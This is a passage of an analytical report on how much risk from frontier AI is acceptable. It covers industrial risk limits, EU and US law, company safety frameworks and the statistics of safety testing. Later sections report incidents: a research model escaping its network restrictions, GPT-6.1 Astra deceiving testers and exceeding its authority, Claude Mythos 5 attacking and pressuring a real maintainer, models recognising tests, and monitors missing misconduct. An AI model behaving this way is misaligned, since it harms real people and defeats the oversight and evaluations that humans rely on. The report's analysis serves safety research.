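Regulators disagree widely on these curves. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable frequencies ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

### What these limits would mean for extinction

A yearly risk of death of one in a million is broadly acceptable for one person. The same yearly risk of human extinction equals about 8,000 expected deaths a year, though all the deaths would come in a single event. If the British curve continued in a straight line to 8 billion deaths, the highest acceptable frequency would be 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE meant its criterion only for major industrial sites, so this is an illustration, but it shows how far limits on one person's risk differ from limits on events that kill many people. The extended limit is almost a million times lower than 1 in 870,000,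 the upper estimate of the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, and nobody could confirm that an AI system met it.

Many published estimates of AI risk exceed even the limit for individuals. Spread evenly over time, the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% in a century is five times the British limit for the public, and Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% in a decade is a hundred times the limit. Anyone who accepted those estimates and applied the British rule would normally have to reject advanced AI whatever its benefits, even if they gave no weight to future generations.

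The economic models allow far more risk. In one of Jones's cases, people should accept a one-off risk of up to 29% in return for faster growth and doubled life expectancy. This is mainly because he counts the lives AI would save, whereas the British limit is based on the danger alone. Suppose an AI carried a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 2,000 but halved everyone's yearly chance of dying from other causes, from 1% to 0.5%. Each person's total risk would fall from 1% to 0.55%, yet the AI would still exceed the British limit. That limit seems too strict if everyone really gets the benefit. HSE itself points out that electricity kills a few people every year and saves many more.

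The few limits proposed for AI are loose by industrial standards. Scott Aaronson's limit of 2%, spread over a century, is 1 in 5,000 a year, the highest frequency HSE tolerates for an accident that kills 50 people. The AI Futures Project's example limit of 1% a month for each company is more than a thousand times the British limit for the public.

### When the severity has no limit

Safety engineers often rank dangers by multiplying probability by severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so a safeguard that cut the probability from 10% to 0.1% would leave the score unchanged, and every system with any chance of causing extinction would share the top rank.

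Feakins and colleagues suggest using ALARP to avoid this problem. The developer asks whether the next safety measure is worth its cost, rather than calculating the total risk. It may choose to deploy the system once the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety.

A developer can use ALARP to decide when to stop reducing risk only if someone first puts a finite value on extinction. If extinction is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is infinitely valuable, so no finite cost can be disproportionate, and the developer would have to take every possible measure, including not building the system.

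One way to put a finite value on extinction is to count only the people alive today and value each life at HSE's £2,264,000. Extinction would then cost about £18,000 trillion. Removing a one-in-a-million risk for one year would be worth £18 billion, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer might have to spend £180 billion. Removing a 1% risk for one year would be worth £180 trillion even without that factor. That is more than the world economy produces in a year, so at risks that high, using a finite value would lead to almost the same decisions as using an infinite one.

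HSE's accounting rules would also favour delaying AI. A company may count only its own costs, not those that fall on the public, and if a safety measure only postpones production, the company may count little more than the interest on the postponed income. An AI company that applied these rules could not count the deaths of patients waiting for a cure, which Bostrom treats as the main harm of delay. A fair test for AI would have to count those deaths.

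Even with better accounting, ALARP only partly determines whether a risk is acceptable. HSE applies it to risks that are already below the upper limit, and believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". Inspectors also start from established good practice, but Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI lacks the well-established standards of other industries. A developer could therefore show that it had done everything practicable and still be running an unacceptable risk.

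### Should AI have a numerical limit?

Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds, which are limits on the estimated probability and severity of harm. A threshold applies directly to harm, unlike a limit on what a model can do. Regulators could use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that companies do not spend heavily on one danger and neglect a worse one. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. Because the limit does not prescribe safeguards, companies can adopt better ones as they invent them.

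The main argument against thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Companies could exploit the uncertainty to produce low estimates that look scientific. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and dividing the work. For example, one person could estimate how much a model would help a terrorist obtain a pathogen, and another how much it would help the terrorist release it. It is also difficult to agree on what a life is worth or how cautious to be. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

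A risk limit also needs to specify which hazards it covers. American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI regulator allowed a risk of one in a million from each of a hundred dangers, the total could reach one in 10,000.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safety measures. Companies would then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. If estimated risk exceeded a risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, but it would not automatically have to stop. The paper does not propose a number for the risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think regulators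 should eventually set them, because companies have weaker incentives to protect the public.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a major biological attack. Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year will attempt one, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The model may then raise each group's chance by at most 1 in 200,000, half the original chance. The capability threshold is therefore the point at which the model makes success 50% more likely. The company tests for this by measuring how much the model helps volunteers with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. A more capable model that raised each group's chance to 1 in 1,000 would add about 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, so its safeguards would have to block 99.5% of that help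 to stay within the limit.

The calculation shows what the tests are for and gives critics specific assumptions to challenge. Capability thresholds are easier to test than risk, but how well they limit risk depends on the estimates used to set them. If 200 groups are trying instead of 20, the same threshold permits ten times the intended risk.

### Where AI differs from other industries

Regulators of older industries have been able to learn from accidents. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976. An AI regulator could not correct its rules after an extinction, so it has to work out which rules are needed beforehand.

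AI also has no fixed use. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety-critical industries judge harm within a specific intended context. A heart pump has one purpose, so its maker can weigh the benefit against the danger. A general-purpose model can help one user design a vaccine and another design a pathogen. Its abilities also depend on the tools and products that other companies connect to it. The benefits of a model may therefore outweigh its risks when a hospital uses it, but not when the same model is released to the public.

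The danger from AI also crosses borders. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, since companies offer their models globally and a cyberattack can reach any connected computer. When British ministers called the risk at Canvey Island just tolerable, Parliament had discussed it, and the people at risk could vote for a different government. No institution has comparable authority to accept a risk of extinction for the whole world.

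## How do AI companies and laws decide what risk is acceptable?

Under European law, the developers of some AI systems will soon have to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Neither that law nor the American state laws on AI give a figure for this level. These laws leave most of the decision to the companies, which write their own safety policies.

### The European duty for high-risk systems

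The EU's AI Act imposes detailed duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applications or AI built into medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must then reduce these risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable".

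The developer starts by removing or reducing risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it can't remove, and gives users information and, where appropriate, training. The developer also has to choose measures and "probabilistic thresholds", then test the system against them before selling it.

Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants under 50 and 16% of older ones. If the developer had set a maximum gap of three percentage points, the program would fail and have to be redesigned. A version with a two-point gap would pass, and the developer would then consider this risk together with the others, such as a leak of applicants' data. Article 9 of the EU AI Act contains no reason why a gap of three points is acceptable and a gap of six is not.

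The article doesn't specify who must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though in practice it will usually be the developer. It also doesn't mention benefits, so the developer has no explicit rule that a large benefit may justify a remaining risk, as the maker of a heart pump does under ISO 14971. The duty to reduce risk as far as technically feasible doesn't mention cost, so it may be stricter than Britain's ALARP rule.

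Legal scholars noticed these problems early. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the European Commission's draft unworkable and supported amendments that would have let developers consider reasonableness, costs and benefits. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable residual risk" in line with ALARP and the legal principle of proportionality. This interpretation would make the duty more practical, but courts cannot settle whether it is correct until the duty applies.

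An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duty until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 9 also covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Taken literally, this excludes dangers that no design can reduce, the kind that most concerns Yampolskiy.

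### Europe's rules for the most capable models

General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Commitment 4 of its safety chapter describes how a company should decide whether a risk is acceptable:

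1. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. The model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
2. The company explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this will keep them acceptable.
3. It assesses the model and adds a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after testing, and people can get around safeguards.
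4. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must, as necessary, withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The safety margin can change the decision. Suppose a company will release a model without special safeguards only if it makes a novice at most 50% more likely to succeed in producing a dangerous virus. The company measures an increase of 36% in tests, which is within the limit. But earlier tests missed up to a third of what users later got models to do, so the true figure could be 54%. That is over the limit, so the company would have to add safeguards or hold the model back.

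As in older industries, an AI company must stop if its model fails a rule set in advance, but the AI company writes the rule itself. Commitment 4 sets no maximum risk and gives no instruction to weigh benefits, so two companies with identical models could reach opposite decisions and both comply, as long as each could justify its rule.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

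### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets no probability at which that risk becomes unacceptable.

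A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is unclear. The fine gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A court could recognise that a company had broken a promise to stop at a risk of 1 in 10,000, but probably not that it had broken a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

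New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires companies to publish frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that takes effect at the same time, adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

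None of the three laws sets a maximum acceptable risk or requires developers to weigh risks against benefits. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 came closer, because it would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final law does not include that ban.

Companies can answer several of these laws at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers both California's catastrophic risks and Europe's systemic ones.

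### Anthropic's move away from a fixed limit

In the first version of its safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet some of its recommendations for the industry, but says it cannot commit to following all of them alone. It has also made some commitments that apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

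Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do research on the best models. If the risk of catastrophe were 12% with Anthropic pausing alone and 10% with it carrying on, carrying on would be the better choice. But that would not make a 10% risk acceptable, and people outside the industry could still reasonably want a government to stop all the companies.

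The argument also depends on Anthropic's own view of how careful it is compared with its rivals, and on the assumption that a pause would not persuade any of them to follow. Outsiders can't easily check either one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, criticises Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* for abandoning its commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, and had specifically warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar ones. He admits that many people still thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

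Anthropic now explicitly counts benefits, and publishes regular reports that explain whether it believes its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. This is closer to the rule for medical devices than to Britain's upper limits, except that the people who bear the risk of an AI model can't refuse it.

The reports describe risk mostly in words. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they did, Anthropic thinks catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance, a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% would put the remaining risk at up to 0.4%, and a reader who takes it to mean 5% would get up to 2%. Even 0.4% would be far above the limits in most hazardous industries.

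### How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it can help a novice create a known biological threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

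OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, the safeguards must be in place during development too. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders make the decision, overseen by a board committee.

OpenAI's framework doesn't say how small a risk has to be to count as sufficiently minimised. OpenAI often mentions the benefits of AI, but this test doesn't include them, so a model's ability to help cure cancer would not officially justify weaker safeguards. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 500 people would fall below this level, although it would count as a catastrophe under California's law.

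The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also relies on capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. The company argues that one developer's precautions are worth much less to society if others don't adopt them. In its original framework, from February 2025, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. Meta said at the time that it considered both risks and benefits when deciding how to release a model.

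These policies commonly include a promise to halt development if worrying abilities appear before the safeguards are ready, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Whether a company has to halt depends on its own view of what its model can do and which safeguards are good enough.

### Why a capability threshold is not a level of risk

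The risk from a model depends on its abilities, who can use it, how many of those people want to cause harm, and how well the safeguards work.

For example, suppose a company releases a weak model without safeguards, and it adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major cyberattack. A stronger model would add 5 points without safeguards, but its safeguards block 98% of the dangerous help, so it adds only 0.1 points. Only the stronger model is above the capability threshold, yet it adds half as much risk as the weaker one.

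OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026, with stronger safeguards, even though the model had passed the company's highest risk threshold. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

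This did not necessarily break the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. But the 2025 framework did not specify any for the Critical level, so OpenAI had to decide which safeguards were good enough when it already had a commercially valuable model. Setting a criterion in advance would have avoided having to decide at that point.

Companies have defined some capability thresholds much more precisely than the risks those capabilities pose. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. If computing power and better methods together normally bring a ninefold improvement in a year, a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold improvement. There is no similar calculation for the risk that would remain after the company's safeguards.

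### How small marginal risks add up

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds compared with a baseline, such as the tools already available. It is sensible to consider this in a single decision. If anyone can already download a model that gives dangerous advice, withholding an equally capable one deprives people of its benefits and makes them only slightly safer.

Marginal risk is much less useful for controlling total risk. Suppose two companies each have a model that would, on its own, raise the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 3%, and that having both models is no worse than having one. Either company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because attackers would use the other. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, but withdrawing both would cut the yearly chance back to 1%.

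The total risk can also rise if the baseline moves. In the table, the yearly chance of an attack starts at 1%, and each new model adds as much risk as the rule allows.

| Rule | After 1 model | After 10 models | After 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model may add a tenth of the current risk | 1.1% | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| Each model may add a tenth of the original risk | 1.1% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| All models together may add a tenth of the original risk | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

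Under the first rule, every company can say its model increases the risk by only a tenth, even though the risk has grown almost sevenfold by the end. Measuring against a fixed baseline slows the growth, but only a limit on the total risk stops it, and no single company can enforce such a limit.

OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. To decide whether a model has reached the High threshold in biology, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not change when competitors release new products. But when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models.

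If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it finds that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but it allows a large reduction. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the competitor's blocked 50%, OpenAI could meet that condition at 60%. Whether it could make such a reduction would then depend mainly on what it considered a meaningful increase in risk.

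### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It also postponed its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the company's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold.

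Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant expense and delay, and that new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%. If the monitoring raises a serious alarm, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

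Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been under this kind of monitoring, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Any policy that relies on capability thresholds has this weakness, since a company that underestimates a model will also give it too few safeguards. OpenAI said in August that the Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, and that it would rewrite the framework.

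The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to work offline got round the network restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, much longer than the 30 minutes staff were supposed to have. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

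Both pauses show that a leading company will sometimes accept delays for safety, even in a race. But each came after a model had escaped its limits, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. The pauses are better evidence that the company reacts to accidents than that it can prevent them.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the model involved in that month's incident. In tests, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without asking first.

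Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. A model that gives up too easily is less useful, but one that never gives up may do things its user has not allowed. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes her saying GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting honestly on its work.

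No capability threshold would have led to this decision, because the problem was the model's behavior, not its capabilities. A model that lies about its actions can be more dangerous than a more capable one that reports them honestly.

It is unclear how much risk OpenAI was willing to accept. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, yet OpenAI had released Astra. The company may have had good reasons to treat Astra differently from the later model, but nobody outside it can tell without a published limit.

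Shelving the model may also have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work, and the company plans to train the same underlying model further. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Sam Altman treated the decision as a normal part of business. It would be harder to shelve a model that customers loved and that behaved well in ordinary use, but that carried a small risk of catastrophe.

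### The move to safety cases

On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

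OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before its public release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access, and says it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

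The reviews are better than a single decision at launch because a model can cause harm while still in the laboratory, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A safety case also requires a company to explain its reasoning, but it does not determine how much risk is acceptable.

### What outside assessments found

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

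The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score for copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several compared their risk with that of competitors, which the researchers warn could gradually lower standards across the industry. The policies also often used phrases such as "may consider", even for decisions as important as whether to pause.

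The scores measure written promises, so a careless company with a detailed policy could outscore a careful one with a short policy. They reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The criteria follow a framework that SaferAI staff helped to write, so the low scores partly reflect one organisation's view of what a policy should contain. The assessment also predates the changes of 2026, including Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

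The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader and more recent comparison, again ranked Anthropic first overall, while OpenAI led on risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The American company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all received failing grades. These grades matter for the argument about marginal risk because a company can easily look careful if it compares itself with its weakest rivals.

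Ziosi and colleagues conclude that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it. They sort the unsolved problems into three kinds: those where scientists disagree, those where established methods do not fit AI, and those where people agree on what to do but have not done it.

### Is the flexibility justified?

Companies give two main reasons for avoiding fixed limits. The first is that the technology changes too fast. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will then be needed. OpenAI's experience supports this, since it wrote most of its framework in 2023 and found it out of date less than three years later. A company that promised to use particular tests might have to keep running them after they stopped being informative.

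Fast-changing technology is a good reason to stay flexible about tests and safeguards, but a weaker one for leaving the acceptable level of risk undefined. A company could promise to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 and change its methods as often as it liked. It might not be able to show that it had kept the promise, but the public would know its target. Fast-changing technology also doesn't explain the weak governance that SaferAI found. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, although neither requires new science.

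The second reason is competition, and here the companies have a stronger case. A limit that binds only the most careful company may do little to reduce the total risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, therefore wants laws that apply to every frontier developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that people cannot reduce the risks of AI to "precisely zero" but can make them very small with the right choices. He considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, and proposes compulsory risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of development.

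Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Common standards would make it easier for each company to be careful without falling behind. But if the companies controlled the body, they would still be deciding how much risk to impose on everyone else.

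## Can anyone show that the remaining risk is low enough?

A limit on risk protects people only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. Testing works well for common failures, but showing that a failure is very rare may take millions of trials, and testers cannot run trials of an extinction.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose an AI system fails each task with probability p, and testers give it n independent tasks. The probability that it passes them all is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and n is 300, this is about 5%. Testers who see 300 passes in a row can therefore reject any failure rate above 1% with about 95% confidence, because a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in about 95% or more of such 300-task tests. In general, after n passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, since (1 − 3/n)^n is close to e^(−3), or about 5%, when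 n is large.

| Independent trials, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes 3 million trials if none fail, and about 4.7 million if one does. Even that bound may not be reassuring, since a service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 100 times a day.

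In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out what such limits mean for aircraft computers. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure. The exception is software that acts rarely and runs quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait would be only 16 days.

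*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for how likely a system is to keep running without failure, for an observer who knows only that it hasn't failed so far. After t₀ years without failure, the chance of another t years is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After one year, the chance of a second is 50%, and the chance of ten more is 9%. To be 99% sure of the next year, the observer would need 99 years without failure. Prior knowledge can help, but most of the confidence then has to come from that knowledge rather than from the test. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure must almost believe in that figure before the test begins.

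Developers can fix the faults they find, but the remaining ones are harder to find. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini also describe a military-style command and control program whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault. This problem is worse for AI, because retraining a model to correct one behaviour can change others, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

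### Why AI is harder to test

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. AI tests often meet neither condition. Suppose testers write a million prompts that are variations on 1,000 themes, and the model behaves the same way throughout each theme. They have only 1,000 independent trials, so the upper bound is 3 in 1,000 rather than 3 in a million.

Conditions of use also change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in a new setting from tests in an old one. Customers constantly put AI models in new settings by connecting them to new tools. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that giving AI agents more computing power changes how capable they appear and how difficult a task they can solve. A test that uses little computing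 power may therefore miss what a user with more of it could get the model to do. In July 2026 the institute also reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, which makes scores harder to interpret.

Nobody can launch a superintelligent system three million times to measure how often it causes extinction. Testers can instead count warning signs, such as attempts to disable a monitor. If a model makes no such attempt in 3,000 trials, the results show that it does so in at most one task in 1,000. That is useful, but to estimate the risk of catastrophe, testers would also need to know how often an attempt would lead to catastrophe, and no safe test can measure that.

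### When a model may know that it is being tested

In July 2026, UK AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model instead tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the usual cyber safeguards, so this is not the rate ordinary users would see.

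Forty-three runs were enough to expose the problem because it was common. If the model had behaved this way once in 1,000 runs, the same test would have missed it 96% of the time.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, but when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. A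 model's answers to questions about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence of how it will act during a long task.

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did much better, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it was aware that it might be under evaluation. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from these results because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the outcome.

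This weakens the evidence from good results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research in four models. That result is less reassuring if a model inclined to sabotage would have known to behave well during the test.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose also that a safe model always passes a test, while a dangerous one fails it 90% of the time when it doesn't recognise it as a test. If a dangerous model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If it recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%. If it always recognises tests of this kind, a million passes are no better evidence of safety than one, because the 3/n rule then limits the failure rate in tests but not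 in use.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's misconduct as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 called real people simulated while it was attacking them, so a model that believes nothing is real can still harm real people.

Monitoring a model in real use avoids some of these problems, but the monitor can also miss bad behaviour. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

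### The limit set by faulty arguments

Where tests can't reach, people have to rely on an argument that the system is safe, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The overall probability is:

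P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is almost all of the overall risk and about 10,000 times the figure in the report.

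| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk, if the report says one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 10% | About 1% |

Lowering the report's own figure would hardly change the last column. Even a proof that catastrophe is impossible would barely change it, because the proof could contain an error or start from a false assumption.

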